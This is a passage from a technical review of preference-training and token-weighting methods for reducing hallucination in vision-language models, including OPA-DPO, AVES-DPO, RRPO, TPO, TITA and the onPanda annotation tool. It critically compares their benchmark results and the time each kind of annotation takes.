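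The other two terms, the image term and the anchor, mostly keep the model from repeating itself endlessly. This happened in 15.7% of the smaller model's AMBER descriptions without the image term and 6.7% without the anchor, compared with 0.6% under the full loss. Hallucination rates also rose, to 15.4% and 13.2% respectively.

Weighting the image term too heavily can make the descriptions worse, though. When Yang and colleagues increased its coefficient from 0.2 to 1, the smaller model's AMBER rate fell to 9.3% and its Object HalBench rate to 9.7%, the lowest in the paper. But coverage also fell, to 43.5%, and a fifth of the descriptions got stuck repeating themselves, so choosing settings by hallucination rate alone would have selected the worst model.

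### How much data, and which data

With only 600 items, OPA-DPO had lower hallucination rates than most of the methods compared. More items did little for the model after the fine-tuning step but kept improving the final model. The smaller model's AMBER rate fell from 15.1% with 2,400 items to 11.6% with 4,800. Without the fine-tuning step, more data did not help consistently. The smaller model's rate fell from 26.8% to 22.6%, but the larger model's rose from 25.6% to 27.5%.

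These item counts understate the supervision because each item includes a second, independently written reference answer as well as a correction. The reference answer is the preferred response in the RLAIF-V dataset, meaning that an open-source model judged it to contain fewer errors than the alternatives. It guides GPT-4V's revisions, serves as an example in fine-tuning, and is the chosen response in half of the preference loss.

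No ablation removes the reference answers, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from the corrections. OPA-DPO's 600 items also can't be compared directly with 600 of RLHF-V's human corrections, because those came without reference answers.

### A model's own answers against reference answers

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, tested the value of on-policy text more directly. They first trained LLaVA-1.5-7B for one round with reference answers as the chosen responses, after which 48.7% of its Object HalBench descriptions still contained a hallucination. For the next round, the model wrote five answers to each prompt. The answer that a classifier rated least likely to contain a hallucination became the chosen response, and the one rated most likely became the rejected response.

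Ordinary DPO on these pairs reduced the hallucination rate on Object HalBench to 13.7%. When the team kept the rejected answers but replaced the chosen ones with reference answers, the rate fell only to 24.3%. The corresponding rates on MMHal-Bench were 34% and 48%. The Object HalBench gap, 32 responses out of 300, is well beyond chance, and the team designed the swap to keep the quality of the chosen answers comparable.

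This is good evidence that a model learns more from DPO on its own answers than on somebody else's. It is weaker evidence about span corrections, because a reference answer differs from the rejected answer throughout. In their text-only experiment, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found a similar penalty for freshly written answers but not for revisions of the model's own answers.

Yu, Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that one training step on an off-policy token cannot narrow the lead of the most likely wrong word over the correct alternatives, so a dominant hallucination stays dominant. But the proof excludes any token being trained on. In a correction pair, those tokens include the wrong word and its replacement, so the proof doesn't rule out "cake" overtaking "cat".

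*Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) examined the effect of training on samples rewritten by GPT. The log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses dropped, the final loss was higher, and the model separated the two responses less clearly. This too was general rewriting that moved the text away from the model's own style. A more relevant test would group minimal corrections by how probable the replacement words were under the reference model and train on each group separately.

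### AVES-DPO: the model rewrites its own answers

If outside text is the problem, the model could write the corrections itself. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (Lim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) does this with LLaVA-1.5, using a method called AVES-DPO.

LLaVA can't reliably find its own errors, so other models check its descriptions. A parser breaks each description into objects, attributes and relations. Two object detectors, YOLO-World and Grounding DINO, check whether the objects are in the image, and two versions of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL settle disagreements. The Qwen models also check attributes and relations, and propose replacements from a fixed list. LLaVA then uses these results to rewrite its description, and adds missing details. The new version goes through the same checks, and LLaVA tries again if they find another error. The pipeline discards the sample after three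 failed attempts by the smaller LLaVA model or five by the larger one.

The model supplies only the wording of the feedback that Lim and colleagues label "self". The knowledge of what is wrong comes from outside the model, as in RLHF-V.

The OPA-DPO paper compares 200 of LLaVA's own corrections with GPT-4V's corrections of the same kind of text. The original model gave GPT-4V's corrections a clearly lower average log-probability per token than the hallucinated text, while it gave LLaVA's corrections about the same probability as that text. The researchers then trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 5,200 pairs from each source.

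| Training | AMBER, responses with a hallucination | Object HalBench, responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4V's corrections | 31.7% | 38.4% |
| LLaVA's own corrections | 12.6% | 12.2% |

The gap is large, but the two sets of corrections differed in more than who wrote them. Lim and colleagues asked GPT-4V to enrich the descriptions as well as correct them, so its versions were far from minimal edits. The checkers gave LLaVA a diagnosis and filtered its corrections, whereas GPT-4V had to find the errors itself. The checkers' vocabulary also includes all 80 COCO classes, which are the objects Object HalBench counts. A fairer comparison would give GPT-4V the same diagnosis, ask it only to fix the errors, and filter its corrections the same way.

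AVES-DPO also paid heavily in coverage, and the price rose with the amount of data.

| Training pairs | AMBER, responses with a hallucination | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 23.2% | 48.3% |
| 1,300 | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| 2,600 | 16.1% | 44.4% |
| 5,200 | 12.6% | 40.8% |
| 8,100 | 11.0% | 38.7% |
| 10,900 | 10.1% | 37.8% |

Coverage before training was 50.5%. Every increase in data lowered both coverage and the hallucination rate, even though the pipeline added detail to the chosen responses. OPA-DPO's fine-tuning step alone had the same 23.2% hallucination rate as AVES-DPO with 600 pairs, but its coverage was higher, at 52.8%. The two papers' baselines differ by only a point or two, which is too little to explain the gap in coverage.

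The larger model did worse. Its hallucination rate fell from 31.0% to 17.6% on AMBER but rose from 54% to 58% on MMHal-Bench. Its score on MME, a test of general perception, dropped from 1,528 to 1,364, with the largest decline in reading text in images. On-policy corrections can evidently do damage too. The method's clearest success was on AMBER's yes/no questions about relations, where accuracy rose from 58.5% to 66.6% for the smaller model and from 63.0% to 77.5% for the larger one.

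### P²-DPO: do text edits teach a model to look?

In *P2-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly against correcting responses after the fact. They repeat the off-policy objection and add that such corrections are "vision-agnostic" because the original and corrected responses differ in wording but share the same image, so training does little to improve how the model uses the image.

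Their formal argument divides the model's parameters into those that mainly handle vision and those that mainly handle language. DPO's push on the vision parameters is proportional to the difference between two gradients, one for each response. If the gradient changes smoothly with the text, then

$$\lVert g(y_w) - g(y_l) \rVert \le L \cdot d(y_w, y_l)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the texts and $L$ is a constant. A small edit means a small distance, and so a small push on the vision parameters.

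The inequality sets only an upper limit, and $L$ could be large. Changing "cat" to "cake" is a tiny edit, but it depends entirely on what is in the window. Words that were already right contribute most of what cancels between the two gradients, and a minimal correction is meant to produce this cancellation. The argument also assumes that the editor has no visual evidence beyond the original text, but RLHF-V's annotators looked at the image.

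The off-policy objection is that corrections are too far from what the model wrote, while the visual objection is that they are too close to it.

As evidence of the policy gap, Zhang and colleagues measured how much more probable the chosen response was than the rejected one under the base model. The average score was −58.5 for RLHF-V's pairs, and the model assigned the uncorrected response a higher probability 68% of the time. The averages for their own two kinds of pair were 12.4 and 45.6. But one would expect a useful correction to score negative, since a model usually makes an error because it assigns the wrong words a higher probability. Length may also contribute, because RLHF-V's corrected responses are usually longer, and longer texts usually have a lower total probability.

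P²-DPO (perceptual processing DPO) makes its preference pairs by changing the image. In one kind of pair, the model writes the chosen response with a close-up of the region it was attending to, and the rejected response with that region obscured. In the other, the chosen response comes from the clean image and the rejected one from a noisy copy. The prompts come from the RLHF-V dataset, but training does not use the dataset's human corrections.

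| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 39.1% | 29.0% |
| DPO on RLHF-V's corrections | 34.5% | 39.5% | 29.3% |
| P²-DPO | 26.7% | 38.2% | 24.9% |

These are the shares of AMBER responses that contain a hallucination. RLHF-V's corrections made no clear difference to any of the three models, while P²-DPO helped two of them. The paper gives no coverage figures. Its ablation table lists 29.3% for the full method on LLaVA instead of 26.7%.

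The comparison also includes V-DPO, a variant of DPO that gives visual input more influence. Trained on RLHF-V's human data, it lowered LLaVA's rate to 27.3%, almost as far as P²-DPO did. The corrections therefore helped LLaVA under a different loss, which counts against the claim that text edits can't guide a model's use of the image.

A test on questions about text in photographs supports the critique more strongly. When LLaVA was already attending to the right region, it answered 66.3% of questions correctly before training, 65.7% after DPO on RLHF-V's corrections and 70.1% after P²-DPO. RLHF-V's corrections did not help the model read the text it was attending to, although presumably few of them concerned text in images.

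Self-generated pairs also contain errors. Qwen3-Max compared P²-DPO's 5,733 raw pairs with RLHF-V's human answers and judged that 510 (9%) had a bad chosen response or ranked the two responses in the wrong order. P²-DPO's automatic filter caught 236 of these.

### Whose errors, and how much rewriting

Four studies have trained LLaVA-1.5-7B by preference on corrections from outside the model, with no fine-tuning first. Their results on AMBER vary widely.

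| Study | Model that made the errors | Corrections | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | GPT-4V, minimal changes | 34.7% | 22.6% |
| Alqahtani and colleagues | Apparently LLaVA-1.5-13B | LLaVA-1.6-34B, flagged errors | 35.9% | 25.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | A mixture of other models | Human annotators | 36.4% | 34.5% |
| Lim and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | GPT-4V, with added detail | 32.5% | 31.7% |

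Outside corrections worked well when they fixed errors made by the model being trained, or by a closely related model, and left most of the text alone. They did little when the errors came from other models or when the corrector also enriched the text. This is only a pattern across papers, because the losses and settings differ and Yang and colleagues' run had reference answers to draw on. It suggests that corrections from an outside editor can work if the model being trained wrote the original response and the editor changes little besides the errors.

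## Token-weighted losses that need no human spans

RLHF-V's annotators corrected the model's responses, which also produced a record of the words they changed. The dense DPO loss gives those words more weight. This weighting doesn't require a person, because a program can find the changes by comparing the original and corrected responses. Other methods derive token weights from pairs that no annotator corrected, or from how much each word depends on the image. Several of these methods beat ordinary DPO, but in the clearest ablation most of the gain came from a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. Only one experiment compares automatic weights with RLHF-V's human-marked spans, and it still trains on the annotators' rewritten text.

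CHiP (Fu and colleagues) lists every run of more than two tokens in the rejected response and treats those missing from the chosen response as hallucinated. Taken literally, this rule flags too much. "A cat sits" doesn't appear in the corrected bakery description, so "sits" gets extra weight along with "cat". When the loss term that emphasises these segments was dropped, the share of LLaVA-1.6's Object HalBench descriptions with a hallucinated object rose from 4.9% to 8.6%, although the MMHal-Bench result changed by only one response in 96. But the term is itself a complete DPO loss with a coefficient of 3, so dropping it removes a good deal of training as well as the emphasis.

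### How RRPO makes its pairs

Refined regularized preference optimization (RRPO) also needs no annotators for the text. Sarkar and Etemad (2025) developed it in *Self-alignment of Large Video Language Models with Refined Regularized Preference Optimization* for models that answer questions about videos.

The training pairs are built from public datasets of videos, questions and reference answers. Between 25 and 50% of each frame is masked and the frames are shuffled, so that the model has to fall back on language patterns, and only its wrong answers are kept. For open-ended questions, GPT-4o-mini judges which answers are wrong. If the answer is long, GPT-4o-mini also lists the key differences from the reference answer and writes the model's mistakes into a copy of the reference. For example, a reference answer that mentions a cake in the bakery window would become the chosen response, and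 a copy with "cat" in place of "cake" would become the rejected one. This produced 21,000 to 25,000 pairs for each of three models.

This pipeline inserts the model's errors into text the model did not write, while RLHF-V's annotators removed errors from the model's own text. As with POVID, a model trained on the longer answers could learn to tell edited text from original text.

Training VideoChat2, one of the three models, on its own mistakes helped only when it had made them on damaged videos. Mistakes made on masked and shuffled videos raised its score on VideoHallucer, a hallucination test, from 23.1% to 32.9%, while mistakes made on undamaged videos lowered it to 16.0%. Sarkar and Etemad suspect that the undamaged videos produced pairs that generalise poorly. VideoChat2 had also seen much of this data in earlier training, so many of its remaining "mistakes" may be due to faulty reference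 answers.

### The RRPO loss

Let $y_{w,i}$ and $y_{l,i}$ be the correct and incorrect versions of the $i$-th differing span. With $\rho$ as the log-ratio of a span, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_i \big[\rho(y_{w,i}) - \rho(y_{l,i})\big]\Big) + \alpha \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{w,<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{w,<t})\big)$$

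(The paper's formula gives the penalty the opposite sign, but its code adds it, as here.)

RRPO's preference term gives tokens in the differing spans a weight of one and all other tokens a weight of zero. Dense DPO approaches the same emphasis when $\gamma$ is very large, but RRPO doesn't divide by length. In the invented example used for dense DPO, the edited words had total log-ratios of +1.5 and −3.0, so RRPO's margin is 4.5. With $\beta = 0.5$, its preference term is 0.10, compared with a loss of 0.07 for ordinary DPO and 0.53 for dense DPO. Dividing by $N$ changes the loss much more here than ignoring the shared words does.

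At each token of the chosen response, the penalty compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token with the reference model's. Without it, the model could increase its reward by producing the right key words in short or incoherent answers. The penalty also works against the intended training, since it discourages any increase in the probability of "cake" where "cake" is correct, but $\alpha$ is small (0.01 to 0.05).

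Sarkar and Etemad argue that RRPO trains more stably because fewer tokens contribute to its gradient. Their proof compares upper bounds on the gradients of RRPO and ordinary DPO, but a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller gradient. When the preferred and rejected responses are nearly identical, much of DPO's gradient cancels anyway.

### RRPO against DPO and dense DPO

The main comparison trains LongVU, a 7-billion-parameter video model, with different losses on the automatic pairs. TVBench tests whether a model understands order and movement, VideoMME covers videos of all lengths, and MLVU covers long ones. All scores are percentages, and higher is better.

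| Training | Average gain | VideoHallucer | TVBench | MLVU | VideoMME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39.2 | 53.7 | 63.6 | 56.2 |
| DPO | 0.7 | 40.9 | 54.3 | 63.6 | 56.6 |
| Dense DPO | 0.9 | 41.7 | 54.2 | 63.6 | 56.7 |
| TDPO | 0.8 | 41.4 | 53.9 | 63.8 | 57.0 |
| DPA | 0.7 | 40.3 | 54.6 | 63.9 | 56.9 |
| RRPO without the penalty | 0.6 | 39.1 | 54.9 | 63.9 | 57.4 |
| RRPO with whole-response rewards | 1.7 | 43.0 | 54.3 | 64.5 | 57.8 |
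| RRPO | 2.5 | 44.0 | 56.5 | 64.5 | 57.7 |

Dense DPO again did about as well as ordinary DPO in this second test of RLHF-V's weights, which used much more data and a different kind of model. Its largest advantage was 0.8 points, on VideoHallucer. The category scores on that benchmark move in half-point steps, which suggests about 1,000 items in all and a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the advantage is too small to show a clear benefit.

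In the ablations, most of RRPO's gain came from the penalty. Combined with ordinary whole-response rewards, the penalty gained 1.7 points on average. Adding the span rewards to the penalty brought another 0.8 points, mostly on TVBench. Span rewards without the penalty did no better than DPO and left the hallucination score unchanged, so knowing which words differ helped only when the penalty kept the rest of the answer stable.

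TDPO adds a similar token-wise penalty to DPO, but inside the sigmoid. Sarkar and others developed DPA, RRPO's forerunner, for images. According to *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026), DPA replaces correct phrases with hallucinated ones and penalises the hallucinated phrase relative to the correct one. It compares the two phrases' probabilities directly, without a reference model in the reward. Sarkar and Etemad object that this comparison becomes inaccurate after the first error, because each later phrase's probability depends on the text before it. Later phrases also follow different text in RRPO, but RRPO removes part of the problem by measuring each phrase's probability against the reference model's in the same context.

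They also measured each model's KL divergence from the reference model, which was about 20 for DPO and about 1 for RRPO. Dense DPO also moved far from the reference, which they attribute to weak regularisation. Dense DPO's division by $N$ may contribute, but ordinary DPO moved far without it. How far DPO moves a model also varies with the setup. Yang and colleagues found that it barely changed LLaVA-1.5.

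TDPO and DPA stayed about as close to the reference model as RRPO did but gained no more than dense DPO, so staying close was not enough to do well.

RRPO also used a learning rate ten times as high as DPO's, so the loss wasn't the only difference between them. Sarkar and Etemad say that RRPO's smaller, steadier updates make the higher rate possible. On VideoHallucer, RRPO also beat DPO on the other two models, 55.7% to 53.3% on LLaVA-Video and 32.9% to 22.1% on VideoChat2. These benchmarks score answers to questions, so they don't show whether the trained models leave more out of their descriptions.

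### Weights from image dependence

The weights can also come from the model's own behaviour. In text-only work, *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the model judge which of two responses is better and weights each token by the attention it receives. *GAW-PO* (2026) gives each rejected token a weight between 0 and 1, with lower weights where penalising the token would interfere with the preferred behaviour. In a correction pair, that should protect the accurate words that follow an error.

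For vision-language models, the image offers another signal. Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-Negative Tokens*, compare a token's probability $p$ given the real image with its probability $p'$ given a heavily noised copy:

$$d_t = \frac{p - p'}{\max(p, p')}$$

If "bakery" has a probability of 60% with the real image and 12% with the noised one, $d_t$ is 0.8, and the token is image-positive. A value near zero means the image hardly affects the word's probability. A clearly negative value means the word is more likely with the noised image.

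They use these values in ordinary fine-tuning on existing image descriptions, without preference pairs. For a description of $T$ tokens, the version that emphasises image-negative tokens multiplies each token's loss by

$$w_t = T \cdot \frac{e^{\tau u_t}}{\sum_s e^{\tau u_s}}, \qquad u_t = \max(0, -d_t)$$

The average weight is one. With $\tau = 0.5$, no token can get more than 1.65 times the weight of another, compared with a factor of five in dense DPO. A second version emphasises image-positive tokens by using $\max(0, d_t)$ instead. Within each row of the table below, the model, data and number of epochs are the same, and the weights apply only in the second half of training. Each cell gives the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object, followed by the share of real objects named.

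| Model and training examples | Ordinary loss | Image-negative emphasis | Image-positive emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 23,000 | 54.2% / 78.3% | 51.2% / 78.4% | 56.8% / 78.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 150,000 | 57.0% / 78.7% | 48.8% / 77.6% | 52.2% / 79.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, 23,000 | 54.6% / 77.3% | 51.0% / 76.6% | 52.4% / 77.8% |
| PaliGemma-3B, 23,000 | 51.0% / 76.3% | 47.8% / 74.4% | 52.8% / 79.1% |
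| Bunny-8B, 71,000 | 44.4% / 74.4% | 40.4% / 73.5% | 44.0% / 75.9% |

Emphasising image-negative tokens lowered the hallucination rate in all five rows and usually slightly reduced the number of real objects named. Emphasising image-positive tokens increased the number of real objects named in every row, but it raised the hallucination rate in only two rows and lowered it in the other three, although Shen and colleagues conclude that it raises both.

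Each figure comes from a single training run, and another experiment suggests that runs vary a lot. Removing a random 20% of the 150,000 examples and training with the ordinary loss lowered the hallucination rate from 57.0% to 50.4%, compared with 48.8% using the token weights. Much of the largest improvement in the table could therefore reflect an unusually bad baseline run.

A model can hallucinate less when it trains harder on image-negative tokens, which are words unrelated to the image, because most of these tokens don't name objects. Emphasising them therefore means training less on naming things. RLHF-V's weights do nearly the opposite by emphasising the words that depend on the image. This is safe when an annotator has checked those words, but in an unchecked description it reinforces true and false objects alike.

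Image dependence can't replace that check. Shen and colleagues found that the image hardly affected the tokens for most real objects and most hallucinated objects in LLaVA's descriptions. Image dependence still carries some information about hallucination, since *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) reports that hallucination becomes less common as image dependence rises in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The paper's method uses image dependence to distribute credit among tokens in reinforcement learning, while a separate reward determines whether the response was good.

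### TITA: guidance while the model writes

*Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents TITA, a method that leaves the vision-language model unchanged and steers it with a smaller one. The large model first answers the same question about an image and several altered copies of it, such as crops and noisy versions. It then merges its answers to the altered copies into one, which is used as the chosen response, with its answer to the original image as the rejected one.

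A small model, TinyLLaVA-1.5B, trains on these pairs with a version of DPO that omits the reference model. The log-probability it gives a response then serves as the reward. Because that log-probability is a sum over tokens, the small model can score every possible next word while the large model writes. If $\pi$ is the large model and $\pi_r$ the small one, the probability of the next token is

$$\pi_{\text{guided}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{\lambda}$$

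Suppose the large model gives "cat" 50%, "cake" 30% and "plant" 20%, while the small one gives them 10%, 60% and 30%. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the best value in Chen and colleagues' tests, the combined probabilities are 28%, 50% and 22%, and the model writes "cake".

As in ordinary DPO, the training labels apply to whole responses, and the small model has to learn which tokens matter because no step marks individual words as wrong.

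| Large model | Descriptions with a hallucinated object | False object mentions | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.8% → 20.3% | 14.9% → 5.6% | 85.9 → 91.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 48.3% → 23.5% | 14.1% → 6.6% | 85.9 → 92.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.1% → 10.5% | 9.4% → 3.8% | 91.3 → 96.1 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-27.5B | 41.3% → 12.5% | 11.7% → 4.9% | 88.8 → 94.7 |

The description scores come from 500 COCO images. Guidance added only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per response for the two newer models, and training the small model took 0.4 hours.

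These reductions are large, but the token-level guidance may not be the cause. SeVa, which trains LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO on self-generated pairs, reached 20.5% on the same images, which differs from TITA's result by one description. On descriptions, TITA's advantage over SeVa is that its training takes less compute. Chen and colleagues also didn't try guiding LLaVA with TinyLLaVA before TinyLLaVA's preference training, so some of the gain could come from combining two models.

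They also don't report how many real objects the guided models named. CSR, another of their baselines, reached 21.0%, and Lee found that stopping the untrained model early reproduced 86% of CSR's gain on COCO. TITA's similar score could have a similar cause, although its merged training answers are meant to include more detail. The POPE results also need caution. Judging by Neuhaus and Hein's relabelling, so many of the original labels are wrong that a model that answered every question truthfully would score only about 94, so Qwen's 96.1 can't be due to better perception alone.

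### Automatic weights on RLHF-V's pairs

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) made the only comparison with human-marked spans, in *Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation*. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on RLHF-V's 5,000 pairs without using the marked spans, and compared the result with RLHF-V's own method.

Their method, TPO, also uses a noised copy of the image. Let $s_i$ be the raw score the model gives token $y_i$ with the real image, minus its score with the noised one. TPO converts this into a factor $c_i$, equal to $0.5 + \sigma(s_i)$ in the chosen response and $1.5 - \sigma(s_i)$ in the rejected one, and replaces the token's log-ratio in the DPO loss with

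$$\log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})} + \log \frac{c_i}{c_i^{\text{ref}}}$$

Gu and colleagues describe this as multiplying each token's probability by a reward. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the reward becomes an added bonus and every token's log-ratio still has a weight of one. The bonus encourages the model to increase $s_i$ throughout both responses.

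The model can do that without using the image more closely. If it adds the same amount to the raw scores of all possible words only when given the real image, every $s_i$ rises but the words' probabilities don't change. On reference answers, the average $s_i$ rose by 3.9 for nouns and adjectives and by 4.0 for all other words, which looks more like a general shift than closer attention to objects.

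| Training | AMBER yes/no accuracy, 7B | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate, 7B | AMBER yes/no accuracy, 13B | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 61.5% | 71.3% | 53.1% |
| DPO | 77.5% | 58.3% | 83.2% | 51.0% |
| RLHF-V's method | 74.8% | 60.4% | 79.2% | 52.1% |
| TPO | 79.3% | 51.0% | 83.9% | 45.8% |

TPO beat RLHF-V's method on both models, but so did ordinary DPO, which has no token weights. Comparing TPO with DPO is fairer because they had the same learning rate and number of epochs, while the RLHF-V runs followed Yu and colleagues' settings. On AMBER, TPO led DPO by 1.8 points on one model and 0.7 on the other. On MMHal-Bench, it led by seven and five responses out of 96, where the standard error is about five responses.

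TPO still depended on the annotators' corrections. With 1,000 pairs, its accuracy on AMBER was 72.5%, barely above the untrained model's, and it needed 3,000 pairs to reach 78.9%, though fewer pairs also meant fewer updates. The experiment therefore tests whether the annotators' marks are needed, not whether their corrections are. A program could have recovered the marks from the pairs anyway.

None of the other experiments includes human-marked spans. Sarkar and Etemad tested dense DPO on automatically generated differences, and Shen and colleagues compared their weights with unweighted fine-tuning. The only human feedback among TITA's baselines is LLaVA-RLHF's whole-response comparisons. To measure how much human-marked spans help, a study would have to have people and an automatic pipeline separately correct the same model responses, then train a model on each set of corrections with the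 same loss and settings.

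## The time people need to mark and correct spans

Span corrections save money only if they don't take much longer to collect than comparisons. In two studies that timed both, people took about as long to correct one response as to rank four. A tool released in September 2026 speeds up correction by having the model rewrite everything after the first error. Making corrections reliable is harder, because annotators often disagree about which words are wrong.

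### Correcting the first error and continuing

*onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that the AI company StepFun uses to produce training data. The annotator reads a model's response up to the first wrong token. The tool shows the model's 20 most likely tokens at that point, and the annotator clicks one of them or types a replacement. The tool then deletes everything after the replacement, and the model continues from there. The annotator repeats the process until the response is acceptable.

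In the bakery description, the annotator would change "Two" to "One". The model would then rewrite the rest of the sentence, normally producing "bicycle leans" without help. If it put a cat in the window again, the annotator would change "cat" to "cake". The annotator would make two replacements in total, whereas RLHF-V's annotators would have to change four words. Errors also tend to recur. Someone editing by hand has to find every later mention of the cat, but a model continuing from "cake" will usually stay consistent with it.

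Across all the responses that StepFun's annotators accepted, the model wrote 97.0% of the tokens. The annotators picked 2.1% from the list and typed the remaining 0.9%.

A second check is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Lower perplexity means that the model assigns the text a higher probability. Fresh samples from the model had a perplexity of 1.171, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 85%. Responses corrected with onPanda had a perplexity of 1.181, within the normal variation between samples. Responses edited by hand had a perplexity of 1.596, or about 63% per token.

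This should help if DPO learns poorly from improbable text, as the OPA-DPO paper claims. But an average over 200 tokens reveals little about the few replacement words. onPanda records the probability of every candidate, so its data could show whether improbable replacements are harder to learn.

Unlike in RLHF-V's data, the two responses in each resulting preference pair are identical only up to the correction. The model rewrites everything after it, so the rest can differ throughout. The new text may omit true statements from the discarded text, and DPO would then make those statements less likely. But the model wrote nearly all of both responses, so the corrected one should be recognizable by the annotator's writing habits less often than in RLHF-V's data.

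### Time and quality in a controlled test

Three of StepFun's annotators compared onPanda with two standard methods, post-editing and ranking, on 21 image-description prompts. For post-editing, they changed the model's response in a text box until it was acceptable. For ranking, they put four responses in order and recorded whether the best one was acceptable. On each prompt, each annotator used a different method.

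| Measure | Ranking four responses | Post-editing | onPanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per prompt | 336 s | 681 s | 330 s |
| Mean time per prompt | 684 s | 711 s | 516 s |
| Comparisons won, judged by GPT-5.5 | 28.6% | 54.8% | 66.7% |
| Prompts with an acceptable response | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| Preference pairs per prompt | 6 | 0.95 | 7.43 |
| Workload, from 0 to 10 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 3.1 |

The paper's headline figure, a 52% cut in time compared with post-editing, is based on medians. The mean fell by only 27%, and the total cost of a project depends on the mean. With 21 prompts, a few difficult ones could change the means considerably. The annotators also work for the company that built onPanda and already uses it in production. They practised with all three tools, but may still have known onPanda better than the others.

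GPT-5.5 compared the final responses for each prompt in pairs. Ranking was bound to do badly in this comparison, because annotators who rank responses can't correct them, and for almost half of the prompts none of the four responses was acceptable. Human judges compared only onPanda and post-editing, and preferred onPanda's response in 54.8% of pairs. That is close to an even split, so onPanda seems to have saved time without lowering quality.

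onPanda produces more preference pairs because it keeps each rejected version and pairs it with the final one. These pairs share a chosen response and much of their text, so seven of them probably teach less than seven separate corrections.

Yang and colleagues measured the time people took and the quality of their responses. They did not train a model on any of this data, so how much training on it would help is still unknown.

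Annotation time varied widely in StepFun's production records. Annotators completed 25,596 sessions with images in 3,557 hours, an average of 8.3 minutes each, but the median session took only 1.65 minutes. About half of the accepted responses needed no correction. The sessions yielded about 58,000 corrections, compared with roughly 3,700 in RLHF-V's original dataset. Annotators made three-quarters of the 58,000 by clicking a suggested token. The method saves time only when errors are rare, because an annotator has to stop the model every few words if most of a response is wrong.

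### Earlier timings

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, found that detailed feedback need not take longer than comparing whole answers. Their workers checked a text-only model's answers to factual questions against reference passages. In one task, they marked the errors in a single answer by type and corrected the answer. In another, they compared four answers. Both tasks took about six minutes per question, whereas writing a good answer from scratch took about 15.

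*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) measured the extra time for marking alone, again with text-only models. Annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long responses, and those who also marked the spans they liked and disliked took 455 seconds, only 9% more. A language model then rewrote the disliked spans, which turned one preference pair into about ten.

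Reading and checking probably take most of the time in all these tasks. If so, marking adds little time once someone has read a long response carefully. In the translation study by Kreutzer and colleagues, correcting took five times as long as marking, but the annotators worked on single sentences and had much less to read.

These times also help compare the time needed for RLHF-V's 200 corrections with that for 2,200 pairwise rankings. Ranking four responses yields six pairs, so each pair took about 114 seconds on average in StepFun's test, and post-editing a response took about six times as long. The study by Wu and colleagues also gives a ratio of six, though StepFun's medians would give 12. At six to one, 200 corrections take a little over half as long as 2,200 pairwise rankings. LLaVA-RLHF's crowdworkers compared only two answers at a time, which takes longer per pair, so corrections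 would save even more time there.

All of these times are far above the 20 seconds per item behind HSA-DPO's estimate of what human feedback costs.

Annotators might work faster still if a model flagged doubtful tokens first. onPanda does this in a simple way by colouring each token according to its probability, and one annotator found that checking the improbable ones first saved time. Annotators who do this could miss hallucinations that follow language patterns, such as a sink in a kitchen that has none, because the model gives those tokens high probability. A trained detector could do better. Fu, Xiao and colleagues built one for vision-language models, called TLDR (2025). Yang and colleagues say its token labels come from artificially altered text, and they plan to train a similar model on human corrections.

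### Panda-CVL: models attempt the annotators' task

StepFun has released 7,491 of its sessions with images as Panda-CVL, with 6,839 for training and 652 for testing. The text is mostly Chinese, and the responses come from step-1o-turbo, a model with 32 billion parameters. The tasks include visual reasoning as well as description, so not every correction fixes a hallucination. Any other model trained on this data would learn from corrections to responses it did not generate, and the same mismatch seems to have made RLHF-V's corrections less effective on LLaVA.

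The test set measures how well models can do the annotators' job. It contains the 652 final responses that annotators accepted and 1,474 earlier versions that they rejected. A model has to accept the final responses, and find and replace the first error in each rejected version. The overall score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the first and third columns below.

| Model | Good responses accepted | First error found | Found and corrected | F1 |
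|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53.4% | 15.3% | 10.2% | 17.1 |
| GPT-6 | 17.4% | 24.5% | 15.8% | 16.6 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 26.4% | 18.5% | 10.6% | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.6% | 20.0% | 13.1% | 14.6 |
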